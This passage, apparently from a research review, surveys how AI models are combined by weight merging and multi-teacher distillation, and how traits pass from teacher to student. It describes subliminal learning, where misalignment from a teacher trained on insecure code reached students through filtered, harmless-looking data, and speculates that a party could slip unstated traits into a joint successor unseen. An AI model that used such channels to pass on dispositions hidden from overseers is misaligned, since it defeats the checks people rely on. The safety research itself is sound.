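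Mixing a safety-trained model with its own base model shows even more clearly that merging can weaken safe behavior while leaving knowledge mostly intact. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports this for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with mixing ratios from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share increased, scores for avoiding toxic text fell to around the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat, at 60% to 62% for Qwen.

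The paper argues that such a mixture must be at least as safe as the base model. That may be true of these models, but it isn't true of averages in general. An average can behave unlike either parent, as happened with the two small networks with swapped units. In the Gemma experiment, the DARE-TIES merge answered slightly fewer harmless requests than either parent.

Fine-tuning on an ordinary task often weakens a model's safety training, but the same kind of mixing can restore some of it. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging the weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety while still improving performance on the task. Merging in a misaligned model can have the opposite effect. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model merging and safety alignment* that popular merging methods pass on misalignment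 along with expertise.

The proposed remedy is to generate safety examples and use them to guide the merge, which should help as long as the parent models have the same standard of safe behavior.

A single average safety score could miss some of these effects. Song and Zheng warn that a merged model's safety may vary with its level of capability, and recommend checking for this. For example, a merged model might refuse a dangerous request in simple conversation but comply when the same request is part of a difficult programming task.

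### Blending traits on purpose

Refusal is only one disposition. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tried to control five broad personality traits by arithmetic on weights. They fine-tuned copies of a Llama model on dialogue that was high or low in one trait, such as agreeableness, and subtracted the original weights from each copy. The difference is a "personality vector", φ. Adding a multiple of it to the original model gives

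new weights = original weights + α · φ

For a single trait, the model's score on a personality questionnaire rose almost linearly with α (correlation above 0.9). Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale. A language model from another program scored the answers, so the result concerns how the model describes itself in conversation and doesn't establish that the trait guides the model's choices.

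Control was less precise when the researchers added vectors for all five traits at once. The average correlation between the settings and the resulting scores fell to between 0.58 and 0.65, depending on the method, while describing the desired personality in the prompt reached 0.83. The model also got worse at following instructions when the five multipliers added up to more than 2. A merger of two AIs would have to combine many more than five dispositions, some of them in direct conflict.

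The vectors worked in other models, including one adapted for Korean and one that also processes images, but all of these models were built on the same Llama model as the vectors. The experiment therefore shows that a disposition can move between specialized versions of one model, which is much easier than moving it from Llama to Qwen.

The closest thing to a negotiated compromise is an older method from *Rewarded soups* (2023). Developers fine-tune copies of one model, each for a different reward, and then average the copies' weights. By changing how much each copy counts in the average, they can get a range of compromises without training again. The paper reports that these compromises are Pareto optimal, the standard Critch's theorem uses for two parties' joint machine. In practice, this means the experiments found no better trade-off between the rewards.

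Two parties with a common base model could bargain by building a series of mixtures, testing how each behaves in the cases they disagree about, and choosing among them. The Gemma results suggest that they should negotiate over measured behavior rather than the mixing ratio, because an equal ratio can leave one party with almost nothing.

### Parents with no common base

None of the three cross-architecture studies measured dispositions. Fan and colleagues leave safety to future work. Cui and colleagues warn that their method may carry over unwanted behavior from the source model and recommend safety checks on the merged model, but they didn't test for this. Chen and colleagues tested only information extraction and language understanding. The experiments on refusal, toxicity and personality all merged related models, so none of the studies covered here provides direct evidence on whether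 merging weights can transfer a disposition between unrelated models.

The host's dispositions would probably dominate, since nearly all of the weights are the host's, but even a small correction could damage them. In the Gemma experiment, every layer of the fine-tuned models kept a cosine similarity above 0.99987 with the original. If the norm of the weights barely changed, safety training moved them by at most about 1.6% of that norm. Mixing in 2% of an unrelated model with weights of similar norm would move them by about 2.8%. Most of that movement would be in directions unrelated to safety, so it may not do much harm.

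Translating an adapter raises the same problem as learned matching. If the training examples cover a conflict between the parents, they determine how it is resolved. If they cover no conflicts, training doesn't reward the transfer network for carrying over the source's disposition, though the network might do so by accident.

Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could train a Llama model to avoid gambles and a Qwen model to seek them, then merge the two on examples unrelated to risk, once with each model as host. If the merged model always gambled like its host, the source would have contributed skills without its attitude to risk. If it gambled more like the source, then merging could change the host's tendencies even when the examples have nothing to do with them.

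## Distilling several models into one successor

In merges across model sizes and families, one model was always the host and the other could only correct it slightly. Distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of its teachers, might give two unrelated models equal influence over a successor. Several developers now use distillation to build their models, but the teachers are usually closely related to the student.

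### What a student copies

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability, picking a token, and repeating. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher model might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%. A student model trained to match both probabilities learns more from the sentence than one trained only on the right answer. The teacher can have any number of layers of any width, because the student needs only the teacher's final probabilities. If a company keeps those probabilities secret, the student can still learn from the teacher's written answers.

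Copying a teacher's probabilities is harder when the student uses a different tokenizer. Suppose the teacher writes 201 as "2", "0", "1", while the student has a single token for "201". The teacher's probability for "2" covers 201, 25 and every other number that starts with a 2, so the student can't use it as the probability for "201". With several teachers, the developer also has to decide what the student should learn when the teachers disagree.

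### FuseLLM

Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, combined three open models with 7 billion weights each: Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Their method, FuseLLM, works as follows:

1. Start the student as a copy of Llama-2.
2. Run all three models on the same text and record their probabilities at every token.
3. Line up the models' tokens, pairing those with the most similar spelling when there is no exact match.
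4. Keep the probabilities of whichever model predicted the text best, and discard the others.
5. Train the student to reduce a combined loss.

The loss is

0.9 × (error in predicting the actual text) + 0.1 × (difference from the chosen model's probabilities)

Wan and colleagues also tried averaging the three models' probabilities, with more weight on the better predictors. This scored lower than picking the best predictor on all three benchmarks, perhaps because averaging blurs each model's strengths. Picking the best predictor is sensible when the aim is to pass on knowledge. But it also shifts influence toward whichever model predicts better, as Critch's machine does, and predicting text well is no reason to prefer a model's goals.

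The training text had 1.8 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of Llama-2's original training data. The table shows average scores in percent, including those of a control version of Llama-2 trained on the same text without teachers.

| Test | OpenLLaMA | MPT | Llama-2 | Llama-2, same text, no teachers | FuseLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 33.9 | 33.4 | 39.7 | 40.4 | 41.8 |
| Common sense | 59.8 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
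| Programming | 18.1 | 17.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 15.6 |

The teachers added 0.7 to 1.3 points beyond the control. In programming, where both other models were better than Llama-2, the student closed only about a quarter of the gap to OpenLLaMA. It was still mostly Llama-2, which is unsurprising because it started from Llama-2's weights and only a small share of the loss came from the teachers.

The student also got worse at some tasks. On a test about geometric shapes, it scored 22.8%, down from Llama-2's 34.4%. Wan and colleagues partly blame the other two models, which both scored zero. But the control fell even further, to 19.2%, so the teachers probably weren't the main cause.

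### FuseChat and InfiFusion

A follow-up by Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *FuseChat*, used six chat models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights. Learning from all six at once worked poorly, so they made five students from one of them, OpenChat-3.5-7B. Each student learned from OpenChat and one other model. Because the students had the same base, their weights could be merged.

The table shows scores on two tests of conversation. MT-Bench is scored out of 10, and AlpacaEval gives the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's, adjusted for length.

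| System | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChat, same training data, no teachers | 6.88 | 14.5 |
| OpenChat, all teachers at once | 6.99 | 13.4 |
| FuseChat | 7.38 | 17.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, one of the teachers | 7.38 | 23.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, the strongest teacher | 7.59 | 36.6 |
| All six models, with a ranking model picking the answer | 7.28 | 29.1 |
| All six models, with GPT-4 picking the answer | 8.40 | 43.9 |

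FuseChat matched Mixtral on MT-Bench but scored well below both of the stronger teachers on AlpacaEval. A student with 7 billion weights may be too small to learn everything a model ten times its size can do.

*InfiFusion* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's Phi-4 as the student and Mistral-Small and two Qwen2.5 models as teachers. To avoid matching tokens, Yan and colleagues sorted each model's scores for its ten most likely tokens and compared the student's highest score with the teacher's highest, the second with the second, and so on.

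This comparison ignores which token each score belongs to. If the teacher gives "accept" 70% and "refuse" 30%, and the student gives "refuse" 70% and "accept" 30%, the sorted lists are identical and this part of the loss is zero. The student can learn from it how confident to be, but not which option to choose. It has to learn that from the example answers in the rest of the training.

Distilling Mistral-Small and two Qwen models into Phi-4 raised its average score over 11 benchmarks from 75.1 to 79.9. Training on the same examples without teachers raised it to 78.0, and using Mistral-Small as the only teacher raised it to 79.6, so the two Qwen models added only about 0.3 points.

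### How the training objective sets the compromise

None of these benchmarks had to settle a conflict between the teachers' aims. If there is one, the result depends on how the developer measures the difference between a student and a teacher. The usual measure is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. For a teacher's probabilities T and a student's probabilities S,

forward KL = sum over options of T · log(T / S)

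reverse KL = sum over options of S · log(S / T)

Forward KL is high when the student rarely produces outputs that the teacher often produces, while reverse KL is high when the student often produces outputs that the teacher rarely produces.

Suppose two teachers, A and B, can each spend a budget on A's project, on B's project, or on an even split. Each most often picks its own project, sometimes splits, and almost never picks the other's. The student minimizes its average divergence from the two teachers, weighted equally.

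| | A's project | B's project | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Teacher B | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Student trained with forward KL | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.29 |
| Student trained with reverse KL | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

With forward KL, the best student averages the teachers' probabilities. With reverse KL, it multiplies them, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, this gives √(0.70 × 0.01), or about 0.084, for A's project and 0.29 for the split. The three results add up to about 0.457, so the student gives the split a probability of 0.29 / 0.457, or about 0.63.

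The forward-KL student acts like one teacher or the other at random. This resembles the coin flip in Dai's example, except that the student flips again at every decision. If finishing a project takes three decisions and the student is equally likely to follow either teacher each time, it will follow the same teacher throughout only a quarter of the time, and may leave both projects unfinished.

The reverse-KL student favors answers that both teachers sometimes give, and it splits the budget more than twice as often as either teacher does. But it can only find a compromise that the teachers already produce. If neither teacher ever split the budget, the student would also choose between the two projects at random.

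Reverse KL also lets each teacher nearly veto an option by giving it a very low probability. Suppose A's developer trains it to pick B's project with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and to pick its own slightly more often. The reverse-KL student then picks B's project 2% of the time instead of 18%, while the forward-KL student still picks it 35% of the time. Two parties who planned to use reverse KL would each have a reason to train their model, before the merger, to give the other's preferred options even lower probability.

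Training a student on equal numbers of written answers from A and B amounts to using forward KL. Developers who shared only their models' answers would therefore tend to get the random kind of compromise unless they filtered the answers first.

### Grading the student's own answers

FuseLLM's student learned from text written by people. But when a model generates its own text, an early mistake can lead to contexts that its training text never covered. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student generate an answer and the teacher supply probabilities at each token, so the student learns how the teacher would continue after the student's mistakes.

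The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced a form of distillation with several teachers, which Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), at Xiaomi and Peking University, tested in more detail in *MOPD*. As teachers, they trained three copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, one each for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The student started from the same Qwen model. For each question, they trained it to match the teacher for that subject, using reverse KL as the loss.

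| Method | Share of the specialists' gains that the combined model kept |
|---|---|
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 94% |
| Training one model on all three subjects together | 88% |
| Merging by adding the specialists' weight changes | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers | 82% |
| Plain averaging of weights | 33% |

The advantage over simpler methods may depend on how carefully developers tune those methods. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites research in which well-tuned distillation on fixed data did just as well, and merging weights recovered most of the gains.

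Other developers use many more teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distilling more than ten specialists into one model, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve. Most of these reports use reverse KL. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that reverse KL concentrates the student on each teacher's most confident choices and reduces interference between subjects. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which combines four teachers, uses forward KL instead.

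Solar Open 2 and Micius-Flash, like Ma and colleagues' student, learn from only one teacher on each prompt. The choice of KL then matters much less than in the budget example, because a student that can match its teacher exactly has the same target under either KL. The student learns one teacher's preferences instead of a compromise, and whoever assigns the prompts decides which teacher that is. If budget questions go to teacher A, the student learns to pick A's project 70% of the time and B's 1% of the time.

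The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how using several teachers can affect a student model's dispositions. One teacher specialized in reasoning and carrying out tasks, the other in helpfulness, safety and conversation, and the type of task determined which one taught the student. If the safety specialist never taught on long computer tasks, the student's caution on those tasks would have to come from the other teacher or carry over from what it learned in conversation.

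Dividing prompts equally among teachers may not give them equal influence. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports that feedback from an instruction-following specialist varied several times more than feedback from a mathematics specialist, and so dominated the student's training. The student gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage until the researchers rescaled the feedback. Similarly, in Choudhary and colleagues' equal merges, the copy with larger weight changes prevailed. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes how to handle conflicts between teachers in its list of choices that developers have to make.

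### Teachers from another family

Most of these teachers descend from the same model as their student, or at least share its design. Ma and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing their mathematics teacher with a stronger Qwen model with 235 billion weights. Distillation from the original teacher had raised the student's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 45.4% to 51.5%. With the stronger teacher, the student scored only 45.6%. In a variant that compared the 64 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.9%.

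At the start, the student and the outside teacher disagreed about five times as much, with a reverse KL of about 0.19 per token compared with 0.04. The teacher was unlikely to generate what the student wrote, so its feedback mostly penalized the student's choices without indicating better ones. But Ma and colleagues kept all other settings the same, and different settings might have prevented the collapse.

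Other experiments with outside teachers have gone better. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) reports gains from on-policy distillation across model families and tokenizers, including from a trillion-weight teacher to a 35-billion-weight student. But these experiments used one teacher at a time, and reconciling several is harder. *ACTD* (2026) describes distillation from several teachers of different families as largely unexplored.

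*X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on fixed text, using combinations of teachers from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. The best combination scored 1.3 points higher on average than the best single teacher. Combinations of teachers with different strengths, such as mathematics and general knowledge, worked best. Giving each teacher a fixed weight also worked better than giving more weight to the more confident one. Fixed weights would suit rival parties, because neither could gain influence by making its model more confident.

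Their work also shows how much a poor mapping between tokenizers can lower a student's scores. Llama has single tokens for 1,100 two- and three-digit numbers that Qwen splits into digits. An earlier method found no match for these tokens and ended up suppressing them. A Llama student trained this way with a Qwen teacher solved only 2.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one with a weaker Llama teacher solved 12.9%. Sreenivas and colleagues instead link "201" mainly to the "2" that a Qwen model would write first. With the same Qwen teacher and a student from the OLMo family, this raised the score from 4.1% to 32.8%.

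### Distillation between rival developers

Rival developers already distill one another's models, usually without any agreement to combine them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. AsiaOne published the report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

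In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents.

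Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In talks in July 2026, American officials warned that some of the collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft, while Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but not how much of the progress it explains. Measuring that would require training comparable models with and without the American outputs, as Wan and colleagues did on a small scale with their control.

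Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have in turn built products on Chinese open models. Unlike a distilled student, such a product can inherit the original model's weights.

This makes it harder to find models with unrelated origins, since a Qwen model may have learned some of its choices from OpenAI's answers. None of these projects tried to represent both models' goals in a successor. The developers chose the questions and kept the answers they found useful, and the American companies had no say in either.

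### Keeping both models running

Instead of training a student, two parties could use an ensemble that averages the two models' probabilities at each token. In the budget example, this gives the same 0.355, 0.355 and 0.29 as forward KL. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling gives the reverse-KL compromise. Both models keep their original weights, so the parties can later change how they combine the probabilities or separate again.

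However, an ensemble can take a lot of computing to run. The six models in the FuseChat experiment had 162 billion weights in total, about 23 times as many as the student. Distillation only has to be done once and can take little computing. InfiFusion took 160 hours on one graphics chip, compared with an estimated million or so hours to train Phi-4 itself.

Results are mixed on whether distilling several models into one works better than choosing among their answers. When a ranking model chose among the six models' answers, the chosen answers scored slightly lower than FuseChat's on MT-Bench but much higher on AlpacaEval. When GPT-4 chose, the answers scored far higher on both benchmarks, but GPT-4 models also did the scoring, which may have inflated the result.

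Combining probabilities is harder when the models come from different families. In Chen and colleagues' tests on information extraction, two methods that combined probabilities from Llama and Qwen averaged F1 scores of only 41 and 42, compared with 63 for FuseLLM. Wan and colleagues also found that FuseLLM did better than averaging when they combined three specialized versions of one small model, but only FuseLLM had extra training on text from the specialists' fields.

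An ensemble can also behave unlike either model, even though it leaves both unchanged, because each model continues a text that the other helped to write. If A's influence leads to the words "We accept the offer", B continues from those words and may continue a plan that it would never have started.

### Outside the sampled situations

Distillation trains a student to match its teachers only in the situations that the developer samples. Suppose teacher A refuses only irreversible gambles and teacher B refuses all gambles. If every gamble in the training questions is irreversible, A and B give identical answers, and a student can match them perfectly by learning either rule. If someone later offers the student a reversible gamble, A would accept and B would refuse, but the training doesn't determine what the student does.

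Distillation has a similar weakness when it transfers abilities. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B as mathematics specialists, then distilled each specialist into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on easier tests, but averaged 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B on harder competition problems.

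The teachers themselves had lost 11.4 points on those problems, so the students could have inherited the weakness. Wang and colleagues had also made a loss more likely by the way they grouped the tests, because they put a test in the harder group if at least one specialist had become noticeably worse at it. But the loss remained when they switched to a larger teacher, Qwen3-32B, which was better than the original student at most of the tests. The new students reached 99% of the teacher's score on the easier tests but still fell 3.0 points below the original model on the harder ones.

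Combining skills was also difficult. One student learned programming from one teacher and how to handle long documents from another, and improved at both. But it scored 44% on questions about long pieces of code, no better than before, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%.

Two teachers' goals may often conflict in situations that involve both of their fields. Suppose teacher A handles questions about trade and teacher B handles questions about privacy. A profitable deal that requires someone's private data involves both fields, and a student that copies each teacher perfectly in its own field might still treat the deal as neither teacher would.

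More varied training helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments. When they kept the larger teacher but drew 10% of the training problems from a broader collection, the student did better than the original model on all five mathematics tests. Two parties could likewise write training questions that cover every conflict they can foresee and agree on the answers in advance. The student would still have to generalize to conflicts that neither party foresaw, and it might also pick up traits that aren't visible in its teachers' answers. An ensemble would at least use both original models in each new case.

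## Subliminal learning: what passes from teacher to student unseen

A student can pick up a teacher's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) named this effect and found that it depends on whether the two models share a base model. In a merger, the effect might favor the party whose base model the successor starts from.

### The owl experiment

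Cloud and colleagues' basic procedure has four steps:

1. Give one copy of a model a trait, by prompting or fine-tuning it. This copy is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher write something unrelated to the trait, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. Discard any output that refers to the trait or breaks the required format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and test it for the trait.

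In the best-known case, the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model prompted to love owls. *Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

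Harmful traits passed to students in the same way. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless, but the student trained on it still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

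The researchers read many of the examples and found no sign of the traits. Language models asked to detect the traits didn't do so reliably either.

A test on a small digit classifier makes hidden meaning an unlikely explanation. The network has one output for each digit and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. The student starts with the teacher's initial weights and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. It can then classify digits, even though it never saw a digit or a label during training. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, repeated this test and found that the student's accuracy approached the teacher's when there were enough extra outputs.

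### The lineage limit

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. When a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano generated the numbers, a student based on GPT-4.1 nano acquired the teacher's preference, but one based on Qwen2.5 did not. Transfer between different GPT models generally failed too.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, since each could pass traits to the other. Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, a set of weights saved partway through training. If so, the result is consistent with the rule, because both models started from the same weights.

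Similar behavior may partly make up for a lack of common ancestry. According to Brockers and colleagues, the original study achieved transfer between architectures, but only after training the student to imitate the teacher.

The limit also seems to apply to skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 35 billion weights that learned to count letters and then wrote answers to ordinary instructions. In one setup, a fresh copy of the same model trained on these answers reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, 32.5 points above the original. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, which shows that it could learn the skill.

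### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the limit. It covers one small step of training, and it assumes that teacher and student have identical weights before the teacher acquires its trait. For language models, these are usually the weights of a finished base model, not the random weights from before pre-training. A version of the proof for squared error goes as follows:

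1. The teacher takes a small training step that gives it the trait. Call the change in its weights d. The student still has the original weights.
2. Both models receive the same input, such as a request for numbers. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J·d.
3. The student takes a small step to reduce this difference. Its weights change by s = η·Jᵀ·J·d, where η is a small positive step size.
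4. To compare the two changes, take their inner product, which is negative only if they point in broadly opposite directions. It equals d·s = η·‖J·d‖². A square can't be negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's.

The inner product is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for this input. Otherwise the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction. If the teacher took the step that most quickly reduced its error on questions about owls, the student's step reduces that error too, to a first approximation. The proof doesn't depend on what the input is about.

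For example, a model might have two weights, p and q, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is p, and its output on number prompts is p + q. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises p to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to copy the number output. Both weights affect that output equally, so training raises each to 0.05. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, though its training never involved owls.

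Suppose a student from another lineage also likes owls by p, but its number output is q − p. To raise that output to 0.1, training lowers p to −0.05 and raises q to 0.05. The student then matches the teacher's numbers but becomes slightly averse to owls.

The general proof fails for the same reason. Let K be the other student's table of how its outputs depend on its weights, and let G be the difference between the two models' outputs before the teacher acquired the trait. Step 4 then gives

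d·s = η·(K·d)·(G + J·d)

This is no longer a square and can be negative. G has nothing to do with the trait, and K·d and J·d can point in opposite directions. Even a positive result might not mean much, because the same change in weights can have different effects in the two models. If their architectures differ, they may not have the same number of weights, in which case d·s is undefined. Transfer between unrelated models may still be possible, but it is no longer guaranteed.

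*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that, even for models with a shared starting point, the guarantee covers only the student's first training step, while real training takes thousands. As the teacher moves further from that starting point, its outputs give a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change.

Researchers disagree about how much of the starting point the models must share. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar square for the digit classifier and calls shared initialization a strict prerequisite. Brockers and colleagues gave the student new random weights in its hidden layers, and even a different architecture, but kept the output layers compatible with the teacher's. The student still learned to classify digits, though less efficiently. When they randomized the layer that produces the ten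 digit scores, the student's accuracy fell to chance.

Language models from rival developers wouldn't normally share an output layer, so this result doesn't make transfer between them much more likely. Brockers and colleagues suggest the layer that scores each token could play the same role in language models. They leave open whether transfer would work between model families with different tokenizers.

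### How a list of numbers can carry a preference

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the effect comes from a single steering vector in the model's activations. They measured the average shift that the prompt "You love cats" caused in the teacher's activations. After the student was trained on the teacher's filtered numbers, its activations had shifted in a similar direction.

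They then tested whether this shift caused the transfer. When they removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. The vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. In tests on 16 animals, direct steering couldn't make the model favor four of them, and a Qwen student never acquired a preference for any of those four.

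On this account, adding the vector makes the teacher more likely to mention cats and also slightly changes unrelated choices, such as which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the changes in the numbers. A student that is a copy of the same model can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also makes it like cats. A different model has its own accidental links between cats and numbers, so the same data wouldn't make it like cats. In one check, steering an OLMo model toward a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same trait had written.

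*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly proposes that the lineage limit exists because the student must share the structures that turned the teacher's bias into a slight change in its numbers. Adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma models and 1.8 times as strong in Llama models, which suggests that arbitrary features of the weights carry the signal.

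However, the evidence for a single vector is mixed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students of steered teachers imitated a steering vector but students of prompted teachers didn't. The vector-recovery method from *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also failed in preliminary tests with prompted teachers.

Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on training the student with small adapters. Blank and colleagues saw traits transfer only when they trained adapters, not when they trained all of the student's weights, an idea reflected in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) (LoRA is the standard type of adapter). In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that the result depends on the amount of data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher,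 a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all of its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student strongly preferred cats. Developers who train all of a successor's weights on a large dataset therefore can't count on avoiding the effect.

### Transfer between separately trained models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the lineage limit. They used small Pythia and OLMo base models, which let them vary the initialization, the training text and its order separately. They had teachers with a favorite animal write number sequences, then trained students on those sequences under many settings. The table shows how often a student favored the animal more than every control student did, and how much its probability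 of naming the animal typically rose in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
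| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would rarely produce such a result in more than about 4% of runs, so some transfer occurred in every condition. Transfer was usually far weaker between different models, but there were outliers. In one run, a student with a different initialization and data order became 61 percentage points more likely to name the animal.

Among the OLMo models, sharing only the initialization was no better than sharing nothing. In both cases, 37% of runs beat every control, compared with 86% when teacher and student were the same fully trained model. Two developers who agreed only on the same random starting weights might therefore gain little.

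These results show that the lineage limit is a matter of degree. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer of number sequences across base models. The size of the effect in large assistants is less certain, because Tang and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on models with only 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the student worse at predicting text.

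The small models may also carry the signal more simply, in how often they use each number. Tang and colleagues generated random sequences that matched only the teacher's number frequencies. These still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer within Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% within OLMo models. A student from another family might learn more easily from these frequencies than from subtler patterns in the order of the numbers.

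Random variation makes single experiments unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* reports that a topic can transfer strongly with one random seed and not at all with another. *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes a test with five Pythia models that differed in their initial weights and data order. The trait was a tendency to write about entertainment, and a steered teacher chose one answer from each pair of ordinary answers instead of writing numbers. Sharing a seed with the teacher gave students no clear advantage, and two of the five models accounted for most of the successful teaching and learning. The evidence is limited because the test covered only one trait and ordinary answers can contain hints about entertainment.

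Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades the student's own text. Teachers built on the student's base model had no consistent advantage in this setting. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 pairs the outside teacher had more effect than one built on the student's base model.

Training on the teacher's probabilities hides the trait less than training on numbers does, because the probabilities can reveal a preference for bears even when the text never mentions them. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the comparison greatly reduced transfer. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, but there was almost none from a 160-million-weight Pythia model to a 410-million-weight one.

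### When the text still carries meaning

Researchers at LASR Labs, an AI safety research group, found that ordinary text produced much stronger transfer between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, they had Gemma 3 12B answer everyday questions while expressing a fondness for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that mentioned the target, then had another language model check the rest three times and discarded any it flagged. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining answers still came to favor the target.

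The LASR Labs researchers say this "isn't strictly subliminal", because answers to open-ended questions can contain associations with the target. For example, the New York answers repeatedly recommended public transit as a solution to climate change. Some students also learned a related preference instead of the intended one, such as a preference for Lenin from the Stalin data or for Eastern Orthodoxy from the Catholic data. These errors suggest that the students were learning from the meaning of the answers.

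Feng and colleagues describe later analyses of a closely related method. These analyses found subtle traces of the preference in the data, which people and language models could often identify by reading it. The LASR Labs study therefore shows that traits can pass between unrelated models through faint clues in the content, which strict filters can miss, but it doesn't overturn the lineage limit.

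### A possible advantage for one party

Suppose developers A and B build a joint successor from A's base model, train it on equal amounts of text from both their models, and remove every preference they haven't agreed on. A's unstated traits could still reach the successor through patterns in the text that affect models of A's lineage most strongly. B's traits would mostly have to appear in the text's content, where A could see them and object. This is an inference, since the experiments above used only one teacher at a time.

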